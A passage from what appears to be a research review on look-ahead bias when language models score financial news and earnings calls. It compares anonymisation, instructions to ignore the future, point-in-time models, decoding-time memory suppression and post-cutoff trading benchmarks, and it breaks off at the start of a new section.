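Inside the training window, GPT-3.5 did better without the names. Glasserman and Lin argue that memory of the next day's return can only help, so distraction must have hurt more than memory helped. That inference is sound, since a positive change means that D exceeds M and C together, but it doesn't show that M was small.

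They conclude that distraction is strongest for large companies, which GPT-3.5's training data covered most. Anonymising the Reuters headlines raised the return associated with a one-step better score from 15.7 to 20.9 bp, a highly significant increase. The smaller change in the web headlines could be due to chance. The two collections differ in news source as well as company size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

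The Reuters results also suggest how distraction works. Inside the training window, GPT-3.5 rated about 10% of the headlines good or bad only when it could see the company's name. Those ratings were right for 5.2% of all headlines, with an average gain of 1.41%, and wrong for 5.0%, with an average loss of 1.38%. So the name led GPT-3.5 to take positions that were hardly better than chance, which diluted the more useful ones. The gains were about as large as the losses, although Glasserman and Lin stress the losses and describe the pattern as overconfidence.

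Hindsight can also make a short-term forecast less accurate. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the headline as bad for Allergan's shares with Allergan's name in it, but good with the name removed. The shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The bad rating may have come from training data about the collapse.

Comparing the two periods gives no clear estimate of memory. Subtracting the earlier difference from the later one gives an M of about +3 bp a day for the Reuters headlines and −11 bp for the web headlines, with standard errors of roughly 4 and 5 bp. Memory of next-day returns should not lower performance, so either D and C changed between the periods or the later sample, with only 314 trading days, is too noisy.

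### What earnings calls lose

Wu, Yang and colleagues tested anonymisation on earnings calls that GPT-4o-mini could not have memorised. The model, whose training text ended in October 2023, scored the tone of 7,352 calls from November 2023 to December 2024. The researchers compared each score with the abnormal return on the day investors reacted to the call, so the test measures agreement with the initial reaction, not later drift.

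| Text that the model read | Correlation with the score from the original | Return per standard deviation of the score | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2.49% | 0.132 |
| Placeholders | 0.864 | 2.33% | 0.124 |
| Masked and reworded | 0.858 | 2.33% | 0.124 |

These R² figures also reflect other predictors, such as analysts' forecast errors and past returns. Without those predictors, anonymisation lowered R² from 0.078 to 0.070, so the tone score lost about a tenth of its explanatory power. Because GPT-4o-mini could not have seen the outcomes in its training data, Wu, Yang and colleagues conclude that anonymisation removed real information. In the terms used above, C was larger than D.

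In a regression on both the original and anonymised scores, the coefficients were 1.8 and 0.8 respectively, and both were clearly different from zero. Adding the anonymised score improved the fit only slightly, raising R² from 0.132 to 0.133, perhaps because averaging two imperfect readings reduces noise or because hiding the name removed a little distraction.

Another test examined what was lost by using a different outcome, whether the rating agency S&P downgraded the company's credit within a year. When GPT-4o-mini read the original call, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade. When it read the call with placeholders, the difference was 4.7 points. Restoring just the numbers and dates, or just the names of companies and people, raised it to 5.8 points. Restoring only place names raised it to 4.9.

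They also asked GPT-4o-mini to support its view on ten credit-risk factors with quotations. After anonymisation, it often chose different passages, and it tended to judge even the same passages more pessimistically. They calculated that reading the same passages differently accounted for about 59% of the lost explanatory power, and choosing different passages accounted for the rest.

The paper found no sign of memory in the downgrade forecasts, which were no better for calls from the year before the cutoff than for calls after it. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a boost from memory almost half as large as the effect. The link between tone and returns was weaker before the cutoff, the opposite of what memory would produce, so the paper treats that check as uninformative.

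The loss was much smaller for news headlines. On 52,716 Yahoo Finance headlines, the return per standard deviation of the score fell from 0.439% to 0.432%, although the entities spaCy labelled made up 38% of the text. These results are compatible with those of Glasserman and Lin, who removed only names and products, leaving the figures that Wu, Yang and colleagues found valuable. Glasserman and Lin also used an older model on short texts, where there was less context to lose.

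### Can the model still recognise the company?

Engelberg and colleagues are more optimistic about anonymisation. In an abstract published by the Universidad de Chile, they report that after they anonymised more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. When the models couldn't identify the company, the tone scores from the original and anonymised articles agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. The researchers treat the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper bound on look-ahead bias.

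The difference is an upper bound on the effect of memory (M) only under two conditions. First, the lost context (C) must be worth at least as much as the removed distraction (D), because the difference equals M + C − D. Glasserman and Lin's result inside the training window, where the difference was negative, violates this condition. Second, neutering must remove all of the memory. Leaving out the articles that models still recognised may also have excluded the famous companies, for which memory is strongest.

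Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied entity neutering to earnings calls from 2006 to September 2023 and asked GPT-4o to name the company. It correctly named the company for every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, and it also identified the exact quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls.

| Neutered text | Larger companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's opening statement on an earnings call | 66% (largest third) | 31% (smallest third) |
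| A month's headlines about one company | 56% (largest tenth) | 9% (smallest tenth) |
| One headline | 7.5% (largest tenth) | 0.6% (smallest tenth) |

In another example from Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from the text of a call with all names, numbers, dates and places removed. The text still mentioned design centres, a retail division, a large delayed order and a recent change in tax law.

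Companies were much harder to identify from single headlines. The model named the right company 7.5% of the time, which is five times the rate of random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. Hiding names and dates therefore conceals the company fairly well in a short headline but poorly in a long document, which is a problem for anyone who wants to score full press releases.

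How often the company can be identified also depends on the model. When Wu, Yang and colleagues neutered their calls, GPT-4o-mini could name the company in only 9% of them. GPT-4o, a larger model, did far better on Lopez-Lira and colleagues' calls, although those also came from an earlier period. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, commercial models released in October 2026 named the company behind masked news 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. Masking that worked against a 2024 model may therefore fail against newer ones.

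A model can recognise a company without remembering its returns. GPT-4o-mini named the company in 67% of the calls with placeholders, all of which took place after its training cutoff, so it must have recognised the business from general knowledge. That recognition could bring back both distraction and useful context. For calls before the cutoff, it could also let the model recall the returns.

A model that can recall a period doesn't always use that memory in its forecasts, as Jia also found in tests of older models. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gave gpt-6-luna economic data without dates for 147 months. The model named the exact month 81% of the time, but its forecasts of consumer confidence did not share the errors in its recall. Among the largest monthly moves, the forecasting system improved on a no-change forecast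 by 1.63 points in months the model could not recall and by 0.17 points in months it could. If the forecasts had relied on memory, the larger improvement would be expected in the months the model could recall.

A model that fails to recognise the company may still be using memory, because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, it might recognise the industry or the economic conditions. To test this, they had GPT-4o reduce each headline to one general sentence about its likely effect on the company. For "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico", GPT-4o wrote that the company might gain revenue from new consumers. From such sentences alone, it correctly named Apple 46% of the time and Nvidia 0.6% of the time.

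This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. GPT-4o also named Apple correctly 39% of the time after its training cutoff, which suggests that Apple was partly a default guess. It identified the industry of consumer companies 62% of the time, against 20% by chance, but did no better than about 21% in any of the other four industries. The logical point still holds, because no recognition test can check every way a model might draw on memory. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents, narrows the possibilities by hiding companies and dates separately as well as together.

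### Telling the model to ignore what happened next

A simpler method is to leave the text unchanged and tell the model not to use later knowledge. A typical prompt, in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), instructs the model to rely only on the data provided and ignore anything it knows about events after the given date.

In a test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o recalled US growth after 2010 almost perfectly despite such an instruction, but the instruction appeared only in the system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). When the question repeated it, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked for the S&P 500's daily level and told GPT-4o to use nothing from after the previous day. It still got the direction of the index right 70% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction and 42% on dates after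 its training cutoff.

*Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave several models the same economic statistics with either the real date or a false one. If the models had used only the statistics, the date should have made little difference. With figures from November 2008, during the financial crisis, every model's forecasts for every indicator were lower under the real date than under a false one, and none of the models could reliably follow the instruction they were given.

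Lopez-Lira and colleagues' proof applies here too. Even when an instruction lowers a model's accuracy, the answers alone can't show that the model stopped using memorized information, regardless of the instruction's wording.

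## How well do models predict when trained only on earlier text?

A point-in-time model is trained only on text from before the test period, so if its scores predict returns in that period, remembered outcomes can't be the reason. Hiding names or telling a model to ignore the future doesn't remove what it has already memorized.

### Building a model that stops at a date

Each of these models is useful for only a short part of a backtest because its knowledge soon becomes outdated. Researchers therefore train a series of models, usually one per year. The model trained on text up to December 2016 scores the announcements of 2017, the next one scores those of 2018, and so on.

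Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, with data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of text. This took roughly 2,000 hours per model on an A100, a processor common in AI research, or about 24,000 hours for the series before any further training.

Continuing to train last year's model on the new year's text takes less computing time than training a new model from scratch. Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, did this with much smaller models of 33.8 million parameters. Training a model from scratch took about 20 hours on a consumer graphics card, and adding a year took about one hour. But later models have also had more training, so they may do better for that reason alone.

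Cost and data both limit the size of models trained only on earlier text. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, note that developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, many of them collected recently, so there may not be enough old text to build a historical equivalent at any price. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained the largest series discussed here, with 4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. On a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, their 2024 model got 72% right, against 76% for Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary Google model of similar size. On easy school science questions, their model got 54% right and Gemma got 82%.

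### How the future can still get in

A training cutoff reliably excludes later text only if the dates on the text are accurate. Suppose a company posts a page about a new product in 2012 and in 2016 adds a paragraph about the product's success. The page may still show its 2012 date, so a researcher who relies on that date would train a model with a 2013 cutoff on the 2016 paragraph.

Yan and colleagues avoided this by using the crawl date, the date a program copied the page from the web. A copy made in 2013 can't contain later edits. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but that only makes the model's knowledge older.

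Documents from commercial databases change too. Capital IQ, which supplied Brini's earnings-call transcripts, holds an average of 3.2 versions of each call and revises them for weeks. Brini kept the version with the most text, so some training transcripts were produced after the training cutoff. These made up 6.7% of the calls available at the 2010 cutoff and between 0.3% and 1.4% at each cutoff from 2011 onwards. This probably does little harm, because the managers had spoken the words before the cutoff.

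Brini made every digit its own token so that a model couldn't use the way years were split into tokens to work out when a text was written. In a vocabulary with multi-digit numbers, 2008 and 2015 would each have been one token, but 2019 and 2024 would have been two.

Teaching a model to answer questions can also expose it to later information, because the people or models that write the example answers usually know what happened afterward. Yan and colleagues had a 2026 model turn documents from each year into about 60,000 questions and answers. The model could use only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words, and a program discarded any pair that broke this rule. Another recent model chose the documents, so hindsight could still have slightly affected which topics were included.

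To check the training cutoffs, Yan and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity on company headlines rose steadily from about 2020. This is expected if its training data included nothing written after the cutoff, although an average over many headlines could miss a small amount of later text.

### The same headlines with and without later text

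Yan and colleagues had each model label 61,290 headlines about individual companies, from 2014 to 2024, as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They compared the labels with the next day's return and simulated a daily long-short portfolio that split the money on each side equally among its shares.

Every headline received two scores. The *clean* score came from the model trained on text only through the year before the headline, so the 2016 model scored a 2017 headline. The *biased* score came from the 2024 model of the same series, whose training text covered the whole test period.

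They repeated this with PIT-4B, the series by Kelly and colleagues, and with ChronoGPT, a series of 1.5-billion-parameter models from *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). Each series has a base version, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions (marked "instruct" or "FT").

| Model | Return per standard deviation of the score: clean → biased | Daily long-short return: clean → biased | Sharpe ratio: clean → biased |
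|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 29.6 → 32.7 bp | 0.57% → 0.90% | 3.37 → 3.52 |
| DatedGPT-instruct | 28.3 → 33.0 bp | 0.73% → 1.02% | 3.20 → 3.65 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 5.9 → 9.7 bp | 0.12% → 0.40% | 0.86 → 1.46 |
| DatedGPT-base | 4.9 → 5.9 bp | 0.09% → 0.24% | 0.78 → 1.27 |
| ChronoGPT-instruct | 5.8 bp → not significant | 0.13% → 0.32% | 0.59 → 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT-base | Not significant | 0.04% → 0.05% | 0.18 → 0.18 |

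Scores from the two best models trained only on earlier text predicted returns, with t-statistics of 13.3 and 11.7. These models did about as well as ordinary models that had read later text, such as Gemma 3 4B (26.9 bp) and Llama 3.2 3B (29.5 bp with instruction training). So a small model can predict returns from headlines without having read later text.

The size of that signal is less certain. The returns are before trading costs, which would be high for a portfolio that changes every day. Yan and colleagues don't separate small companies from large ones or report publication times or entry prices. The clean return of 0.73% a day is about twice what Lopez-Lira and Tang found for overnight news, so it may include some of the initial price reaction. Such a timing error would raise the clean and biased returns alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either return alone.

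How much later text inflates the result depends on the measure. For PIT-4B, the long-short return rose by 58%, but the return per standard deviation of the scores rose by only 10% and the Sharpe ratio by 4%. The Sharpe ratio rose less than the long-short return because the portfolio's returns also varied more. The 2024 model's scores were less spread out, which means that it either answered "neutral" more often or favoured one label. The return per standard deviation adjusts for that spread, so it is the better guide to how much the scores improved. For DatedGPT-instruct, it rose by 17%.

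These gains are also imprecise. Based on the published t-statistics, the 4.7 bp gain for DatedGPT-instruct is roughly twice its standard error, while the 3.1 bp gain for PIT-4B is only slightly larger than its standard error. Instruction training made a far larger difference, cutting PIT-4B's clean predictive power by four fifths and raising DatedGPT's almost sixfold.

ChronoGPT is the only model in the paper whose return per standard deviation did not rise with later text. But it hardly predicted returns to begin with, and the results for its instruct version are mixed. The return per step of the score rose from 0.07% to 0.19% and the Sharpe ratio doubled, but the table reports 0.0 bp for the biased version, apparently because that estimate isn't statistically significant. These results are too noisy to show that later text made no difference.

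### What the biased score adds to the clean one

Yan and colleagues also split the biased score into the clean score and a residual, the difference between the two. They then fitted

Next-day return = β₁ × clean score + β₂ × (biased score − clean score) + company and date averages

If the clean model rated a headline neutral and the 2024 model rated it good, the residual is +1. A positive β₂ means that returns tended to be higher when the 2024 model was more optimistic than the clean model.

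For DatedGPT-instruct, a residual one standard deviation higher was associated with a 26.4 bp higher return (t = 10.65). The difference was 40.1 bp for PIT-4B and 12.2 bp for PIT-4B-FT, but it was not significant for either version of ChronoGPT. Yan and colleagues call this difference the lookahead premium.

The overall gain was only 4.7 bp, so the residual's 26.4 bp, though close to the clean model's 28.3 bp, does not mean that hindsight nearly doubles the forecast. The residual contains every disagreement between the two models, including those that have nothing to do with knowledge of the future. Those disagreements can also improve the forecast, because two imperfect readings of a headline usually predict better together than one does.

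The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If two scores are equally good and equally spread out, with a return of b per standard deviation each and a correlation of ρ between them, the formula gives a premium of

b × √(2(1 − ρ)) ÷ (1 + ρ)

The spreads implied by the tables give a ρ of about 0.56 for DatedGPT-instruct. With b = 28.3 bp, the premium would be about 17 bp even if neither model had hindsight. So about two thirds of the reported 26.4 bp could come from combining two readings. To measure this directly, one could split the score of a second clean model in the same way, perhaps one trained on the same text from a different random start.

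### Other dated models

Kelly and colleagues tested their own series differently and found no gain from later text. They computed embeddings of Dow Jones news from 2014 to May 2020, averaged them over each month, removed the part that well-known company characteristics could predict, and built monthly portfolios from the rest. The PIT-4B versions had Sharpe ratios of around 1.0 to 1.5, against about 0.7 for the base version of ChronoGPT. Portfolios built with models trained only on earlier text performed about as well as those built with the 2024 model. The fine-tuned version trained only on earlier text also earned 11.3% a year that the returns of its 2024 counterpart did not explain.

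Kelly and colleagues suggest that training on future text helps a model predict the next word but doesn't make its embeddings more useful for forecasting returns. They caution that they tested only one dataset and one way of building portfolios. Results for monthly returns are also weak evidence about returns on the first day after an announcement.

Brini's test comes closer to answering that question. It covers earnings calls from 2013 to 2025 for shares priced at $5 or more. The simulated trader trades at the first market close at least an hour after the call begins, which rules out most timing errors. Forecasts based on past returns and company size had a rank correlation of 0.025 with next-day returns. Adding embeddings from the models available at the time raised the correlation by 0.012 (t = 3.0). Forecasts based on the embeddings alone had a correlation of 0.032.

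This supports the finding that some predictive value survives without hindsight, but a trader might gain little from it. Adding the embeddings lowered the Sharpe ratio from 1.73 to 1.67 before costs. A simple count of positive and negative words, which can't memorize outcomes, had a correlation of 0.027 by itself. It added 0.007 to the price-based forecasts, not significantly less than the embeddings did.

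Replacing each model with the 2024 one did not improve the return forecasts at any horizon from a day to a quarter. Replacing some of the models did improve results on a different task, finding the executive's answer to an analyst's question. In the series where each model's training continued from the previous model, a model also trained on the following year's calls ranked the right answer first 0.4 percentage points more often. Extra training on old calls brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the later text.

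According to Brini, ChronoGPT's developers also found no benefit from later text when they used embeddings from ChronoBERT, a related series of models. Their test was mild because the two models they compared differed by only one year of text.

Differences in how researchers used the models may explain why Yan and colleagues found a gain and the others did not. A model that answers a direct question can draw on whatever it memorized about that company and day. An embedding becomes a forecast only through weights fitted on earlier years, so a memory of one company's jump in 2019 helps only if it moves the embedding in a direction that went with higher returns before 2019. Memory can still affect embedding-based forecasts, since Lopez-Lira and colleagues found signs of memorized economic figures in embeddings.

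In *Uncovering Information*, Costello, Levy and Nikolaev (2024) used models trained only on earlier text to measure how much news a filing contains, rather than to predict returns. They trained a 410-million-parameter model on all SEC filings from 1996 to 2006, then made a copy for each of 500 companies and trained it further on that company's own filings. They ran each copy through its company's filings from 2007 to 2023 in order, measuring the news in each filing before training on it.

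The measure comes from information theory:

Information = −Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Each token adds −ln p to the total, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. In an Apple 8-K from January 2007, the sentence that first mentioned the iPhone scored highest, above the news of record revenue.

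On the day of an 8-K filing, the size of the price move rose by 18% for the tenth of filings with the least information per token and by 99% for the tenth with the most. Weighting each word's tone by its information also widened the gap in abnormal returns between the most negative and most positive tenths of 8-K filings, from 0.66% to 3.87%. These are reactions to filings, not forecasts, but they show that a small model trained only on earlier text can tell what is new in a company's text.

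Kakhbod and Li (2025) trained NoLBERT, a 109-million-parameter model, only on text from 1976 to 1995. They also wanted to avoid *lookback bias*, which arises when a model mixes a word's current meaning with an older one. For instance, "running a program" once meant only organising an event.

A test of NoLBERT's training cutoff hid words such as "token" in pairs of sentences, one using the word's meaning from 1976–1995 and the other a recent meaning, such as a cryptocurrency token. NoLBERT was much better at filling in the word when it had the older meaning. But the test covered only 20 words, and GPT-5 wrote the sentences.

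Kakhbod and Li applied NoLBERT to patents and companies' profit growth, not to share prices, so their study provides no evidence on short-term returns. They recommend small models trained only on earlier text for forecasting, and large ordinary models for tasks such as summarising, where the answer is in the text.

### Would a commercial model gain more from hindsight?

The 10% to 17% inflation was measured in models with 1.3 to 4 billion parameters, which can store relatively few outcomes. Commercial models are far larger, and a modest increase in the number of outcomes a model remembers could have a large effect.

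Assuming the 3% daily standard deviation from the earlier leak example, a score based on perfect memory of the return's direction would earn about 240 bp per standard deviation. DatedGPT-instruct's rise from 28.3 to 33.0 bp is consistent with about 2% of its answers coming from perfect memory and the rest from the headline. If a larger model used perfect memory for 10% of headlines, its result would rise from 28.3 to about 49 bp, an inflation of roughly 75%.

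Nobody has measured how much of a commercial model's apparent accuracy comes from training on later text, because that would require a second copy trained only on earlier text. Indirect evidence points to more inflation. In the *Lookahead Propensity* test, Llama-3.3-70B gave a near-certain answer about the stock's direction for 23% of company-days, although many of those answers may have been wrong.

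Size alone doesn't determine how much a model's memory needs to be corrected for. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* uses changes in a model's confidence between dates to estimate how strongly to correct for its memory of five famous companies. On average, the correction was about four times as strong for Qwen2.5-14B as for Phi-4, although both have 14 billion parameters. A DeepSeek model half their size needed as much correction as Qwen.

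### Suppressing memory as the model answers

Removing the effect of an ordinary model's memory while it writes would take much less compute than training a model only on earlier text. Two methods do this by changing the probabilities of the next token, without changing the model's parameters.

The method in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, called FinCAD, runs the same model on two prompts. One contains the financial data and asks for a decision. The other leaves out the data, keeps the company and date, and tells the model to recall what it knows. FinCAD then combines the two sets of probabilities:

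New probability ∝ (probability with the data)^(1+α) ÷ (probability from memory)^α

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives "buy" a probability of 70% with the data and 80% from memory, and "sell" gets the rest. If α is 1, the corrected probability of "buy" is about 58%.

FinCAD finds its recall prompt with a program that tries different instructions and keeps the one that best gets the model to recall the direction of past share price moves. It sets α separately for each company and date. It asks the model to complete a phrase such as "After this date, the stock went" and compares the model's confidence with its average confidence on twelve other dates. If the model is no more confident than usual, α is zero. This is meant to preserve general beliefs, such as that Nvidia is a strong company.

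The tests simulated a trader who could buy or sell one stock but not short it. For five famous companies from 2010 to 2020, FinCAD cut Qwen's returns by 45% on average and Phi-4's by 19%. In the most extreme case, Qwen turned $100,000 into $1.09 million trading Nvidia without FinCAD and into $237,000 with it. FinCAD barely changed the results for 2025, after the models' training cutoffs.

Lower returns don't prove that FinCAD removed memory. All five shares rose enormously in that decade, so anything that made the trader buy less would have reduced the profit. The 2025 result isn't strong evidence either, because α was zero for Phi-4 on every day of that year, so the correction didn't change its decisions. As a side effect, the correction at a fixed strength lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 21 percentage points.

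A more informative test measured how closely a backtest's ranking of models matches their ranking by later performance. Eleven models traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The rank correlation between their Sharpe ratios for 2010–2020 and for 2025 averaged 0.779 without correction and 0.846 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.547 when names were hidden and to 0.482 with a stronger instruction to ignore the future. But eleven models and one later year are a small sample, and FinCAD's advantage disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out. The models also received only summaries of past prices, so the method is untested on announcements.

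Merchant and Levy use two small helper models instead of a second prompt. They train one helper on the text to forget and the other on the text to keep. At each step, the large model's probabilities change according to where the helpers disagree:

New probability ∝ large model's probability × (probability from the "keep" helper ÷ probability from the "forget" helper)^α

Suppose the large model and the "forget" helper both give an 80% chance that the next word after "Calder's shares" is "rose", with "fell" as the only alternative. The "keep" helper, which was trained without the outcome, gives 50%. If α is 1, the adjusted prediction is 50%, so it no longer reflects the memorized outcome. Simple helpers that count three-token sequences also worked well on a general test of forgetting news, with almost no extra computation.

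In a financial test, the method made Gemma 3 27B much less likely to name the company that a given buyer had acquired, and barely lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. Merchant and Levy also asked the model to pick airline shares after making it forget reports from 2014–2016 and keep those from 2022–2024. Its choices changed as intended, but this test removed an outdated reputation, whereas a backtest needs to remove later information and keep earlier information.

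The paper includes no backtest of returns. The method can also fail because of formatting. If the large model starts an answer with a company name where a helper model predicts a bullet point, the difference between the two helpers' predictions at that position is mostly noise. A ten-year test would also need a new pair of helpers for each cutoff date.

A researcher could test both correction methods by applying each one to the 2024 version of DatedGPT and checking whether its scores move towards those of the clean models for the same headlines.

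## What do tests after the training cutoff show?

A model can't remember events from after its training text ended, so researchers can avoid training memory by testing it only on later announcements, without hiding names from the text or having to use a small point-in-time model. Lopez-Lira and Tang tested GPT-4 this way. However, evidence builds up only as fast as companies publish news. The test is also valid only if the researcher knows when the training text ended and no later information reaches the model by another route.

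### When did the training text end?

Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users how current a model's answers are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that these dates don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A date may cover only the main training on general text, and the examples of good answers that developers train the model on afterwards may be more recent. Some developers give no date at all.

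Paleka and colleagues tested a GPT-4o model whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they asked about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in 2023, it did not identify one. When they added an instruction saying its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October.

Researchers can also measure a model's training cutoff by testing its knowledge of dated news. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 with unpredictable answers, such as the date of an actor's death. They then put the questions in date order and used a program to find where a model's answers suddenly got worse.

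| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Measured drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |

A model's own answer about its training cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023 and gpt-oss-120b as September 2021, both at least a year too early. A researcher who relied on either date would have tested the model on events covered in its training data.

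In most of these cases the measured drop came before the stated date, which is safer for a backtest than a later one. But the method finds where most of the knowledge ends, so it could miss a small amount of later text. Some models also refuse to answer questions about recent events even when their training text covered them.

The release date is a safer limit than the cutoff, because a model can't have read anything published after its developers finished it. This holds strictly for models that researchers can download. A commercial model may change during a study, for example if the developer moves a general model name to a newer version. Paleka and colleagues note that most developers keep each dated version fixed, so the researcher should request one and record its name. A commercial chatbot's standing instructions can also contain recent news. Those in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly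 included the fact that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

### When the model can search the web

Some tests let the model look up background information, with a date filter meant to block later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked such filters on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. They limited each search to pages from before the question opened and used a language model to check about 100 pages per question for later information.

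Google returned at least one page with a strong clue from after the date limit for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo's figures were 81% and 55%. Often the publisher had updated an old page without changing its date. In other cases, an unchanged article appeared beside a box of related stories with recent headlines. In a test on announcements, for example, a 2025 article about Calder could carry a link reading "Calder shares jump 9%".

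The researchers then gave gpt-oss-120b the pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages, no better than with no pages, and 0.11 with the pages containing strong clues. The clues made the model look far more skilful than it was, even though it had no memory of the outcomes. The gain would be smaller on a typical question, because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer.

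Even after pages with later text are removed, search results can still reflect later events, because search engines rank old pages using what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. A researcher can avoid both problems by saving the pages before the outcome is known, or by giving the model no search tool.

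### How little a few months can prove

Even if none of these problems occur, a researcher testing a current model usually has only a few months of data from after its training cutoff. We can use the earlier rule, t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(years), to estimate the chance that a profitable strategy will pass the usual significance test in that time.

| Length of test | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 | Chance of reaching it if the true ratio is 1 | Chance if the true ratio is 2 |
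|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 | 7% | 16% |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 10% | 28% |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 16% | 50% |
| 4 years | 1.0 | 50% | 98% |

A failed six-month test is therefore weak evidence against a strategy. A successful one can also mislead if the researcher tried several versions. With ten independent strategies that are all worthless, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 on average over six months, and about 3.1 over three months.

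Counting correct guesses doesn't help much either. It takes about 2,400 independent events to distinguish a model that guesses the direction of price moves correctly 52% of the time from chance. The 56 companies in the next two studies together report about 224 times a year, so collecting that many events would take more than ten years.

A short test also covers only one kind of market. If shares rise throughout, any strategy that mostly buys will look skilful.

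### Replaying the news minute by minute

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a 2026 benchmark by Jackson Wang, tests *agents*, programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to buy and sell. It covers the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. After every fifth market close, an agent receives recent prices for 56 large US companies and the headlines about them published before that close. Its orders fill at the next open, with trading costs.

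The benchmark includes an example of a timing error. A simple rule bought stocks after good earnings or guidance headlines in 2026 and shorted them after bad ones. The rule earned 32.0 bp per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from close to close. It lost 6.7 bp per trade when the backtest used the publication minute and the next open. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned 103 bp each in the first version and lost 8.3 bp each in the second.

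Jackson Wang also devised a check for such errors. It replays the model's recorded answers on copies of the market in which every price and headline after a chosen day is random. If anything the model received up to that day changes, future information has leaked in. The check caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were days the agent traded. When the days were at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

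Across 91 runs with six models, no agent earned a significant *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to +0.1%. A single run is weak evidence, since its alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2% a year. Two runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Removing the headlines made no measurable difference to the agents' returns.

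The benchmark also included a test closer to scoring announcements, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna labelled each headline as good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. Jackson Wang measured how far the price moved in the labelled direction in 2026, relative to the S&P 500. The model's stated cutoff is February 2026, so most of these headlines came after it.

| Price move measured | Earnings and guidance news (341 events) | Other news (2,490 events) |
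|---|---|---|
| Last price before the headline to the next day's close | +0.88%* | +0.21%* |
| First hour after the headline | +0.54%* | +0.11%* |
| One hour after the headline to the next day's close, after costs | +0.24% | +0.01% |
| Next open to the next day's close, after costs | +0.16% | −0.05% |

An asterisk marks a move that differs significantly from zero. The model's labels agreed with the market's first reaction, but trading an hour later earned no reliable return. For news other than earnings and guidance, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large drift. For earnings and guidance, the standard error is about 0.18%, so the true gain from the next open could be zero or as much as 0.5%.

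In another test, GPT-5.6 Luna's tone scores had a rank correlation of 0.021 (t = 2.5) with the next day's return, measured from the next open. That is similar to the small correlations in earlier sections. But the group of shares with the best scores changed so quickly that trading costs of 2.7 bp on each purchase and each sale would have erased the profit. The benchmark also includes data from 2020 and 2022, which the model may have memorized.

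### Betting before earnings and after bad news

Even if news reaches prices before an agent can trade on it, the agent might still profit by trading before a scheduled announcement or by judging that investors overreacted. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Jackson Wang, 2026) tested both strategies on the same 56 companies and three periods, using five models from four developers.

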